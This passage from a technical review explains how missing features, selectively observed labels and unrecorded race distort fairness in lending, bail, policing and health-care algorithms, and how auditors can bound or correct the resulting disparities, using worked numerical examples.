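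Both papers assume that each court assigns judges essentially at random within a given period, and that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. They also assume that the pattern among real judges continues up to a release rate of 100 percent. Some judges released 85 percent or more, so the extrapolation is fairly short, but the records cannot show whether the pattern changes above the highest observed rate. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) avoids this last assumption. It uses the same New York data to calculate a range for the racial disparity in judges' own decisions, rather than a single figure that depends on the extrapolation.

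### Crimes that nobody records

The New York studies count a new arrest as misconduct, but arrests depend on where people live and how the police patrol there, as well as on what people did. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses this problem. A crime that nobody reports or discovers leaves a false zero in the label, just as under-reporting creates false zeros in features.

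*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) describes two ways a crime can go missing from police records. Victims may not report it, often because they think the police could do nothing, or the police may not record it when they do. The paper cites research from Kensington in which the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

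The direction of the error depends on whether residents report the crime or police find it. Suppose two districts have 100 burglaries each, and residents report 80 in one and 50 in the other. A police force using a model trained on these reports will send more officers to the first district and leave victims in the second with less protection. Police usually discover drug offences, so a heavily patrolled district will have more of them on record. Records can therefore understate crimes against a neighbourhood's residents and also overstate offences by them, relative to other places.

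Wu and Frias-Martinez built a model that estimates each neighbourhood's crime reporting rate from poverty, unemployment and other census data, and adjusts its crime predictions to match. In tests on 2020 data from Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis, it was fairer than models without this correction but less accurate. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the data contained only recorded crimes, so correctly predicting an unrecorded crime would count as an error. The estimated reporting rates are hard to check for the same reason.

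### How decisions shape the next round of data

A model's decisions determine which outcomes its developers will see next. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, and each police patrol records three a month. With six patrols in district A and four in district B, the police record 18 offences in A and 12 in B. If they allocate patrols in proportion to these records, A will get six patrols again, and the difference will continue indefinitely. If they send eight of the ten patrols to the district with more recorded crime, they will record 24 offences in A and 6 in B.

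Kallus and Zhou cite Lum and Isaac, who showed that an algorithm trained on police records of drug offences in Oakland would perpetuate unequal enforcement. They also describe Ensign and colleagues' remedy of randomly discarding some of the arrests from heavily patrolled areas to make up for the extra patrols. In the example, the police could keep a quarter of A's 24 records and all of B's, leaving six from each district.

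Lending decisions determine whose repayment outcomes the lender sees. They also change the applicants, since someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a repayment history. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies both effects together and proves that equal results among accepted applicants do not guarantee equal results overall. One common fairness test measures the share of repayers whom the lender approved. It is useless on accepted applicants, because that share is always 100 percent among them.

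A lender might instead predict the missing labels and combine them with the real ones. For the share of each group that would repay, Valdrighi and colleagues showed that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the shares of each group that the lender refused, and ε₁ and ε₀ show by how much it overestimates repayment among those people. When the officers were stricter with group B, the lender refused 80 percent of B and overestimated their repayment rate by 18.75 points, which adds 15 points to B's total. It refused 40 percent of A and overestimated by 20 points, which adds 8. It therefore measures a gap of 7 points between groups that are equally likely to repay.

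A lender can close the measured gap by changing whom it refuses, without narrowing the true gap. Valdrighi and colleagues propose limiting the measured gap and the error term each to half of the largest gap the lender will tolerate. The lender does not know the errors for people it refused, so it estimates those errors from similar people it accepted at any earlier stage. Their algorithm also encourages the lender to approve some unfamiliar kinds of applicants, so that it has more such people to learn from.

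In partly simulated lending environments, the algorithm was about as fair and profitable as one given every true label. But the simulations assume that decisions depend only on recorded features and group membership, so the method is better suited to a lender that already uses software to make decisions than to one whose data come from loan officers' impressions.

### Inferring the missing outcomes

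Reject inference is lenders' term for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. Applying a model trained on approved loans to these applicants adds no information, and in the first example it would predict that 95 percent of the 800 refused applicants would repay. Better estimates need outside data, such as the refused applicants' other debts, which Blattner and Nelson used.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts decide consistently. For example, if every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, a developer might assume that such defendants would have committed misconduct if released. This draws on expert knowledge that isn't recorded in the data, but if the experts share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reflect it.

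In medicine, researchers often know how common a disease is. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, of whom 51 percent had a mammogram within ten years. About 3 percent of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers assumed from national statistics that the rate among all the women was 2 percent, which implies a rate of about 1 percent among those not tested.

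The model's second assumption is that some features affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease. This assumption does not cover race or income, because access to care is unequal. On simulated data, both assumptions generally made the model's estimates more accurate. But an overall disease rate does not show how undiagnosed cases are divided between groups. National statistics can also understate the cancer rate in a group that rarely gets tested, because they count only diagnosed cancers.

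### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can obtain missing labels by approving a few of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it picks 80 of the 800 refused applicants at random and 61 of them repay. Each of the 80 represents ten refused applicants, so the lender estimates that 610 of the 800 would repay. Adding the 190 known repayers gives the correct total of 800 in 1,000. This estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the lender has to make 19 bad loans. Random selection works even when the officers relied on unrecorded signs, because those signs don't affect which refused applicants get a label.

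To compare groups, the lender needs to approve enough applicants at random in each one. Defaulting also harms the borrowers by making it harder for them to borrow later. In a bail experiment, people whom a judge would otherwise have jailed could be released and commit crimes that harm others.

### Calculating the possible range

Without outside information or random approvals, a lender can still calculate the lowest and highest possible repayment rates. In the first example, 190 applicants repaid and 800 have no label, so between 19 and 99 percent of the 1,000 would repay. With ranges this wide, a lender can rarely tell whether two groups differ.

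These partial outcomes can still settle some questions about a particular model. Suppose a lender once approved 80 of 100 applicants of a certain type, and 70 of those 80 repaid. Even if the 20 refused applicants would all have defaulted, a model that approves all 100 makes at most 30 mistakes, while one that refuses them all makes at least 70. If the type is equally common in two groups, switching from refusal to approval makes the model more accurate for both without changing the difference between their selection rates.

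Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) generalized this argument in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A model is on what they call the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other model using the same features can improve fairness or either group's accuracy without making another of these three worse. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the difference in selection rates between the groups. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing model on the frontier. If none would, it constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

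The researchers have not yet applied the method to real decisions, so it is unclear how often it would find such a replacement. If the labels are missing at random (MAR) and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, the frontier can be estimated exactly instead of as a range. The same is true for other measures of accuracy and fairness. A lender that has always refused everyone below a fixed score meets the first condition but not the second.

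## How missing data differs from other sources of bias and combines with them

A model can treat groups differently for reasons besides missing features and labels. Its training data may contain too few people from one group, for example, or its label may be a poor measure of what matters. A developer who misidentifies the cause may choose a remedy that has no effect or widens the gap between groups.

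### A test for missing data

Missing data caused a disparity if filling in every blank with its true value, correcting every false zero and retraining the model would make the disparity disappear. This test changes nothing else, including the people in the dataset, the list of features, the meaning of the label, the cutoff and any other incorrect measurements.

For example, a lender refuses 15 percent of the applicants in group A who would repay and 30 percent of those in group B. After it obtains every missing payslip and retrains its model, it refuses 15 and 20 percent. The gap between the groups has fallen from 15 points to 5, so the missing payslips account for 10 points and something else accounts for the other 5. The amount attributed to each cause can depend on which one the lender fixes first, because errors can reinforce or cancel each other.

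Developers rarely have the true values for everyone, but they can run the test on a sample of records they have completed. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the source of a disparity is easier to find in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's, because an investigator can change an input and run the algorithm again. This works only if the developer has kept the training data.

### Other sources of bias

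Sampling bias arises when the training data contain too few people from a group. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* (Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting kidney injury trained on more than 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, over 90 percent of them men. Completing those records would not add any women. Sampling bias is harder to tell apart from missing data when a group has become small through complete-case analysis, which deletes records with gaps. If a hospital has 5,000 women on file but deletes 4,000 of their records, its model learns from as many women as the model of a hospital that treated only 1,000. The first hospital has a missing data problem because completing the records would bring back the other 4,000 women, while the second needs data from more patients.

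A measurement error is a recorded value that is wrong. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, give readings that are too high for people with darker skin. In *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems*, da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026) attribute this to manufacturers calibrating the devices on too narrow a range of people. This kind of error can occur even when every patient has a reading and there are no missing values to fill in. A false zero is also a wrong value, but unlike a bad reading, it stands in for information that never reached the record.

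Data can accurately record unfair treatment that resulted from prejudice. According to Nazer and colleagues, women in hospital are less likely than men to receive cholesterol-lowering drugs, although they more often arrive with high blood pressure and heart failure. A model trained to imitate those prescriptions would recommend the drugs less often to women, even if the records were complete. Prejudice can also cause data to be missing, as when a doctor doesn't order a test or a lender rejects an applicant and never learns whether they would have repaid. In these cases, supplying the true value corrects the model's error.

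Label bias arises when the label differs systematically from the outcome that matters. Suppose two towns each have 100 cases of cancer, but doctors have found 80 in the first and only 40 in the second because they screen people there less. If the label means "has cancer", the undiagnosed people are wrongly labeled as not having it, and completing the records would remove the difference between the towns. If the label means "has a cancer diagnosis", every value is correct and no data are missing. The data and the model are the same under both definitions, but the problem is harder to notice under the second because checking the records would find no errors.

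Aggregation bias arises when one model is used for groups in which the same features predict the outcome differently. da Silva and colleagues give the example of heart disease models that were built mainly on men's data and missed heart attacks in women, whose symptoms can differ. Zink and colleagues found that family history of colorectal cancer predicted cancer in White but not Black participants, which could be an example of aggregation bias or of missing data. If complete family histories were equally predictive in both groups, missing data would be the cause. If the difference remained, a single set of weights would be wrong even with perfect records.

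A model can also cause harm because of how an organisation uses it. da Silva and colleagues use the term deployment bias for cases such as a rural clinic adopting an algorithm trained at a well-equipped hospital. Completing the records in both places would solve the problem if the algorithm fails because blanks mean something different at the clinic, but not if it fails because the clinic lacks the treatments it recommends. The choice of cutoff also matters, because a high one selects more people from a group whose risks are more spread out, even when every score is correct.

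Some disparities reflect real differences in outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of students from schools with few resources, whose college applications may be weaker. Completing their records would not remove that difference.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost in the following year. The study examined its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

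At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The scores understated Black patients' needs because their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' behaviour could all lead to Black patients receiving less care.

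Complete records would not have removed this disparity, because the cost label had no gaps. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but their care cost $10,000 and $8,200 last year. A model that uses past costs, as this one did, will predict a similar difference for next year. If the cutoff is $9,000, only the first patient gets extra care, even though both records are complete and accurate. Missing diagnoses may also have hidden part of the disparity. The study counted chronic conditions from health records, so if Black patients had more undiagnosed illnesses, the true difference in health was larger than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions.

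Changing the label worked better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and compared the 3 percent of patients each model rated as highest risk.

| Label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
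| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer used its own data on 3.7 million patients to confirm the bias. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The study's abstract reports that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This larger figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have during the year, which aren't available when a model makes its predictions. The 26.7 percent in the table is therefore a better guide to the share that a new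 label can produce.

### Errors that reinforce each other

A patient who cannot reach a doctor has few recorded diagnoses and low recorded costs, so the features and the label err in the same direction. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* examined nearly 2 million people with Medicaid in three states in 2016. Black enrollees had lower spending and used fewer services than White enrollees, though they visited emergency departments much more often. The differences persisted among people who went to the same doctors or institutions.

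Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 severely ill patients with five chronic conditions and 100 moderately ill patients with three. Treating each condition costs $2,000 a year. Patients in A are treated for all their conditions. Patients in B receive no care for two of theirs, so those diagnoses are missing from their records. A severely ill patient in B costs $6,000 a year, the same as a moderately ill patient in A. The table shows the predictions of a model that uses diagnoses and last year's costs.

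| What the developer does | Severely ill, group A | Severely ill, group B | Moderately ill, group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts cost from the records as they are | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Completes the diagnoses but still predicts cost | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicts true number of conditions from the incomplete records | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Completes the diagnoses and predicts true number of conditions | 5 | 5 | 3 |

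Filling in the missing diagnoses changes nothing while the label is cost, because the model can already predict from last year's costs who will cost less. If the developer changes only the label, a severely ill patient in B still has the same record as a moderately ill patient in A, so the model gives both the average of their two groups. Severely ill patients in B get the same scores as equally ill patients in A only when the developer makes both changes. The original error is hard to detect, because an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would find that the predictions were accurate for everyone.

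Payment formulas can have the same problem. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* describes how Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays private plans according to predicted spending, estimated partly from diagnosed conditions. If a group has received too little care in the past, the plans that cover it can receive too little money to improve that care. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* argues that such payments should reflect the cost of meeting people's needs rather than past spending that may have been unfair.

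### Errors that cancel each other

Suppose the model in the example has complete diagnoses but no data on past costs. It cannot distinguish the severely ill patients in A from those in B, so it predicts the average of their costs, $8,000, for all of them. If the developer then adds last year's costs, the predictions become $10,000 for A and $6,000 for B. The new values are correct and the model now predicts cost perfectly, but adding them creates a disparity, because their absence had been offsetting the flaw in the label.

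*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) reports this effect in a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One model predicted costs from 128 features of patients' current health. A second used 150 features, adding past costs, age, sex and race. For any number of places in the programme, the larger model chose fewer Black patients than the smaller one, and fewer patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

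The researchers proved that a developer should leave out a feature if, among people with the same values of the other features, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. (The simplest version of the result assumes that predictions change linearly with the feature.) Suppose police make an arrest for half the offences in district H and a quarter of those in district L, and one resident of each district has two past arrests. The resident of H has probably committed about four offences and the resident of L about eight. If people's later offending tends to be halfway between their past offending and an average of six, the resident of H will go on to commit five offences and the resident of L seven. But police will arrest the resident of H 2.5 times on average and the resident of L 1.75 times. A model that predicts arrests and uses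 the district will therefore rate the resident of H as more dangerous, even though the resident of L will commit more offences. Without the district, the model will rate them equally.

This rule is hard to apply, because a developer who lacks the true outcome cannot check its correlation with anything. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the policing example on data from 25,918 felony arrests, but had to simulate whether people committed further crimes. Adding location made predictions worse when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and better when they assumed that they offended sufficiently more. They also proved that extra features generally help if a label differs from the truth only by random noise.

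The effect of adding race also depends on the label. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants need letters from teachers, some of whom are prejudiced. If students from one group earn better college grades than their letters suggest, an algorithm that uses race can detect and correct for this. In models of Medicare spending, however, adding race can make the predictions mirror past underspending on a group. *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid* describes this danger. Adibi and Sadatsafavi count at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity, and conclude that an algorithm can worsen or reduce disparities whether or not it uses either.

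### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's average error into three parts. Noise is the error that the best possible model would still make with the available features. Bias, in this narrower statistical sense, is the extra error of the typical model that an algorithm produces, for example because it fits a straight line to a curved relation. Variance is the error that comes from chance differences in which people are in the training data. If N, B and V are the three parts, the difference between groups 0 and 1 is

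|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

Bias, variance and noise add up to the total expected error when error is measured as squared error, but for yes-or-no predictions the noise and variance terms need weights, because randomly flipping a wrong answer makes it right.

Suppose a model's error for group A consists of 0.10 noise, 0.02 bias and 0.01 variance, and its error for group B consists of 0.14 noise, 0.02 bias and 0.05 variance. The total errors are 0.13 and 0.21. Training on many more people from both groups could bring both variances close to zero, which would cut the gap from 0.08 to 0.04. A more flexible model would not narrow the gap, because the bias is the same for both groups. The remaining 0.04 comes from noise, and closing it requires better features. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, even the best possible model has unequal errors. A developer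 who wants equal errors must then collect more information or accept a model with more bias or variance than the best one.

Missing data can increase a model's error through variance, noise and bias. Deleting incomplete records leaves fewer people, which increases variance. Filling blanks with one value makes different people look alike, which increases noise. It can also make the relation between a feature and the outcome harder for a simple model to fit, which increases bias. New records from the same source will usually have the same gaps, so adding them can reduce the variance but not the noise.

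To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of people and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the Adult data, a random forest missed 45 percent of high-earning women and 39 percent of high-earning men. The difference shrank by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the researchers estimated that about 4 points would remain with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 11 percent for men and 3 percent for women, and that difference would hardly shrink at all. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41 percent of high-earning women and only 16 percent of high-earning men, which suggests that more detailed job categories might help.

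In another experiment, a model predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. Its mean squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women, and the researchers estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could alone eliminate the difference.

Accuracy did not closely track group size in the third experiment, which used clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict deaths in hospital. White patients made up 71 percent of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 percent. Error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30 percent across ethnic groups, so Chen and colleagues suggest collecting more features or more records for patients with cancer.

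The method assumes that the labels are correct. It would have measured the health-care algorithm's errors in predicting cost, which were small and similar in both groups, and missed the disparity in health.

### Discrimination in the data and in the model

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides discrimination into two types. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data, so no model could avoid it. Epistemic discrimination comes from the developer's choices and from not knowing the best model. To separate them, the paper estimates a frontier, which is the highest accuracy any model could achieve with the given features while keeping the difference between groups within a chosen limit. A low frontier indicates aleatoric discrimination, and a model's distance below it indicates epistemic discrimination.

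The researchers can't test every model, so they search over sets of error rates. Their algorithm finds the most accurate set that meets the fairness limit, then checks whether the features contain enough information to achieve it. If the features don't contain enough, the algorithm rules out that set and tries again. For example, if the features were unrelated to repayment and to group membership, no model could approve a larger share of repayers than of defaulters. The search produces an upper limit on accuracy, which may be somewhat higher than any real model can reach.

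The table compares what the two methods imply about each remedy.

| Remedy | What it reduces, in Chen and colleagues' terms | What it reduces, in Wang and colleagues' terms |
|---|---|---|
| More people | Variance | Epistemic discrimination |
| A better model | Bias | Epistemic discrimination |
| More features, or fewer blanks | Noise | Aleatoric discrimination |

On the full Adult and COMPAS data, Wang and colleagues found that leading fairness algorithms were already close to the frontier. They then erased each feature with a probability of 10, 50 or 70 percent for women in the Adult data and Black defendants in COMPAS, and always 10 percent for men and white defendants. They filled the blanks with each feature's most common value. As the gap between the groups' rates of missing data grew, the frontier fell. The fairness algorithm they tested could still reduce the difference in error rates,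 but only with a much larger loss of accuracy.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of unevenly missing data, because the total amount of missing data increased along with the difference between groups. Erasing the same total number of values, split equally between the groups, would also have reduced accuracy. The researchers trained and tested their models on the same people, so the results also do not reflect the problems of small groups.

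Wang and colleagues calculated the frontier after imputation, so they counted any information that imputation destroyed as a limit of the data. A model that could distinguish real values from filled-in ones might have done better. If so, part of the discrimination they classify as inherent in the data came from the decision to fill every blank with the most common value.

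## Measuring disparities when the audit data are incomplete

To compare a system's error rates across groups, an auditor needs each person's features, outcome and group. Many auditors drop people with missing features, which can hide a disparity among those they drop. If nobody recorded the group attribute, the auditor has to infer it, and mistakes can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

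### Equal error rates on complete records only

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. When its model has all of an applicant's details, it is wrong about 10 percent of salaried people and 30 percent of self-employed people in both groups. Half of each group left their income blank. In group A the blanks are random, but in group B only self-employed people left their income blank.

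| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried applicants with complete records | 400 of 800 | 400 of 400 |
| Self-employed applicants with complete records | 100 of 200 | 100 of 600 |
| Error rate on complete records | 14% | 14% |
| Error rate if every record were complete | 14% | 22% |

An auditor who tests only complete records finds 70 errors among 500 people in each group, and so finds no disparity. Comparing the number of blanks doesn't reveal one either, because both groups have the same number.

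The last row shows how the model would perform with full information. If the lender fills in the missing values and scores these applicants anyway, the filled-in values may cause further errors. The auditor can measure these errors directly by testing the system on incomplete records with known outcomes.

### How far apart the two figures can be

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, proved a limit on this kind of mistake. Let Δ be the difference between the groups' average losses if everyone's data were complete, and D the difference that the auditor estimates from complete records. In outline, the bound is

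|Δ − D| ≤ (s₀ + K × d₀) + (s₁ + K × d₁),

and it holds with high probability. For each group, s is an allowance for chance, which shrinks as the number of complete records grows. K is the largest possible loss on one person. The distance d measures, from 0 to 1, how much the complete records differ from the whole group.

In the example, d is 0 for group A. It is 0.4 for group B, because salaried people make up 80 percent of B's complete records but 40 percent of the whole group. Ignoring chance, the auditor's estimate could therefore be off by up to 40 percentage points. It is actually off by 8 points, because the model's error rates for the two kinds of worker differ by only 20 points.

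The auditor can reduce d by giving each complete record a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that such a person's record is complete. In group B, each of the 100 self-employed people with complete records then counts six times and each salaried person once. The weighted number of errors is 6 × 30 + 40 = 220 out of 1,000, which gives the correct error rate of 22 percent.

If values are missing completely at random (MCAR), everyone has the same probability π of having a complete record, so weights are unnecessary. If they are missing at random (MAR), the auditor can estimate π from recorded facts, which in this example are group and type of employment. If they are missing not at random (MNAR), π depends on unrecorded facts, so the auditor has to make assumptions about those facts. Weighting also requires every kind of person to have some chance of a complete record.

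Zhang and Long tested the upper bound on simulated data with 50,000 people in each group, about half of whom had complete records. The true difference was 0.13, and the bound placed it between 0 and 0.25. That range would rule out an extremely unfair model but could not show that the model was unfair at all. In another simulation, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the smaller group's size, so halving the error took about four times as many people in that group.

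They also deleted values of one feature and of the outcome from the COMPAS data on Florida defendants, and compared a model's accuracy for men and women. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy difference, in percentage points, over 100 repetitions.

| Gaps | No weights | Weights estimated by logistic regression | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| MAR | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
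| MNAR | 5.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

Estimated weights helped a little when the gaps were MAR and hardly at all when they were MNAR. Poorly estimated weights can be worse than no weights. When the researchers estimated them with a support vector machine, a more flexible method, the average error under MAR was 46.5 points. They suggest that flexible methods can predict well which records are complete without accurately estimating each record's probability of being complete. In a smaller dataset of 649 patients from an Alzheimer's study, even logistic regression weights did slightly worse than no weights when the gaps were MAR.

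Estimates based only on complete records can also misstate a model's overall accuracy. *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data* describes an experiment with a model that was right about 77 percent of the time. In one scenario, the estimate from complete records was off by up to 25 percentage points, and nothing in the training data would have revealed the mistake.

### Inferring race from surname and address

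US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so auditors often estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give its formula:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′).

Here r is a race, s is a surname and g is an area, and the sum covers every race r′. Census data provide both inputs, the racial mix of people with each surname and the share of each race's population that lives in each area.

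Suppose that 60 percent of people with a certain surname are White and 40 percent are Black, and that 1 in 50,000 White Americans and 1 in 5,000 Black Americans live in a certain area. Black Americans are then ten times as likely to live there, so the odds that a resident with this surname is Black are 0.4 × 10 to 0.6, a probability of 87 percent.

The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, an assumption that fails when relatives who share a name live near each other. Its accuracy also varies by group. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, cite AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, but 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

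The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its case against the car lender Ally Bank, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics questioned whether BISG's estimates of race were reliable enough for such a case.

### Why the measured disparity is wrong

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. The thresholded method assigns a person to a race if the probability for that race exceeds a cutoff, and drops anyone with no probability above the cutoff. The weighted method divides each person among the races according to the probabilities, so someone with an 87 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.87 of a Black applicant.

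*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses an imaginary city to explain the errors of both methods. Its rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and its poor neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows each applicant's neighbourhood but not their group. The first two lenders in the table are from the paper, and the third is added here. Each gap is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

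| Approval rates | True gap | Thresholded estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area: everyone; poor area: nobody | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B; poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Rich area: 90% of A, 60% of B; poor area: 40% of A, 10% of B | 50 | 62 | 25 |

The thresholded method treats everyone in the rich area as A and everyone in the poor area as B, so it mistakes the gap between neighbourhoods for the gap between groups. The weighted method avoids this, but its estimate of group A's approval rate differs from the true rate by

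−E[Cov(1_A, Y | Z)] / P(A),

where 1_A equals 1 for members of A, Y equals 1 for approval, and Z is the neighbourhood. The error is zero if approval is unrelated to group among neighbours. If the lender favours A over B within each neighbourhood, as the third one does, the weighted method understates the gap. It therefore misses part of the disparity when a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race.

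Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications, for which lenders do record race. When they inferred race from the applicant's area alone, the thresholded method overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them. Raising the arbitrary cutoff from 50 to 90 percent increased the overstatement and left 63 percent of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5 percent.

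Xin and colleagues studied audits that enter inferred race into a regression. Each inferred group includes people of other races, so the effect estimated for that group combines the effects for several races. Suppose Black drivers pay an average of $1,200 for insurance and White drivers $1,000. If 20 percent of the drivers labelled Black are White, and 5 percent of those labelled White are Black, the labelled groups pay averages of $1,160 and $1,010, and the gap shrinks from $200 to $150. This assumes that mislabelled people pay the same on average as others of their race. In data on North Carolina voters, labelling errors depended on an area's racial mix and wealth and were related to insurance prices, so the measured disparity could be too large or too small.

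*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction that compares people with different surnames in the same area. The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, area and other recorded facts are known. In a test on North Carolina voters, the method cut the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84 percent. The assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers reacted to applicants' surnames themselves.

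### What an auditor can still establish

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that no amount of such data can generally determine the true disparity. An auditor can, however, calculate the smallest range that must contain it. If a share p of an area's applicants belong to group A and the lender approves a share y of all its applicants, then the share who both belong to A and get approval lies between

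max(0, p + y − 1) and min(p, y).

The third lender approves 81 of 100 applicants in the rich area and 19 of 100 in the poor area. Between 51 and 70 of those approved in the rich area must belong to group A, as must between 0 and 19 of those approved in the poor area. Group A's approval rate is therefore between 51 and 89 percent. Because the lender approved 100 people in total, B's rate is between 11 and 49 percent, and the gap is between 2 and 78 points. An auditor could prove that A has the higher approval rate without knowing any applicant's group. For the second lender, the gap is between −14 and 94 points, so the auditor couldn't tell which group has the higher rate. For the first, the gap is exactly 40 points, because the neighbourhood fully determines the decision.

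The ranges of possible disparity calculated from real data are often too wide to support firm conclusions. Kallus and colleagues examined 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to infer race. Every range included both the true disparity and zero, so none could establish that a disparity existed. Ranges were narrower in a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race well.

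Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, applied a similar idea to a bank that records savings and occupation, and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. They generated possible combinations of all three variables that fit both sources, and calculated the disparity for each. In 25,000 simulated audits, the range of these disparities always contained the true value. They also suggested using the average as an estimate. For the difference between selection rates, the estimate's errors averaged almost zero but had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so it could be badly wrong in any one audit.

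### When race is recorded late

Some group attributes are missing at the time of an audit but recorded later. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied 5.3 million adult patients of more than 1,000 US primary care practices. The data came from a registry that kept a dated copy of every change, so the researchers could see what an auditor would have known on any date. For 73 percent of patients, race reached the registry late, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days. These delays include both slow recording by the practice and slow data transfers.

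The researchers then reconstructed an audit of the care 1.78 million patients received in the first quarter of 2018. At the end of that quarter, the registry listed the race of only 59 percent of them. Once everyone's race was known, the researchers compared results for that 59 percent with results for the full cohort. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Health measure | Error in a group's rate | Error in the gap between two groups |
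|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hypertension diagnosis | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Depression diagnosis | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Depression screening | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.9 | 2.1 |
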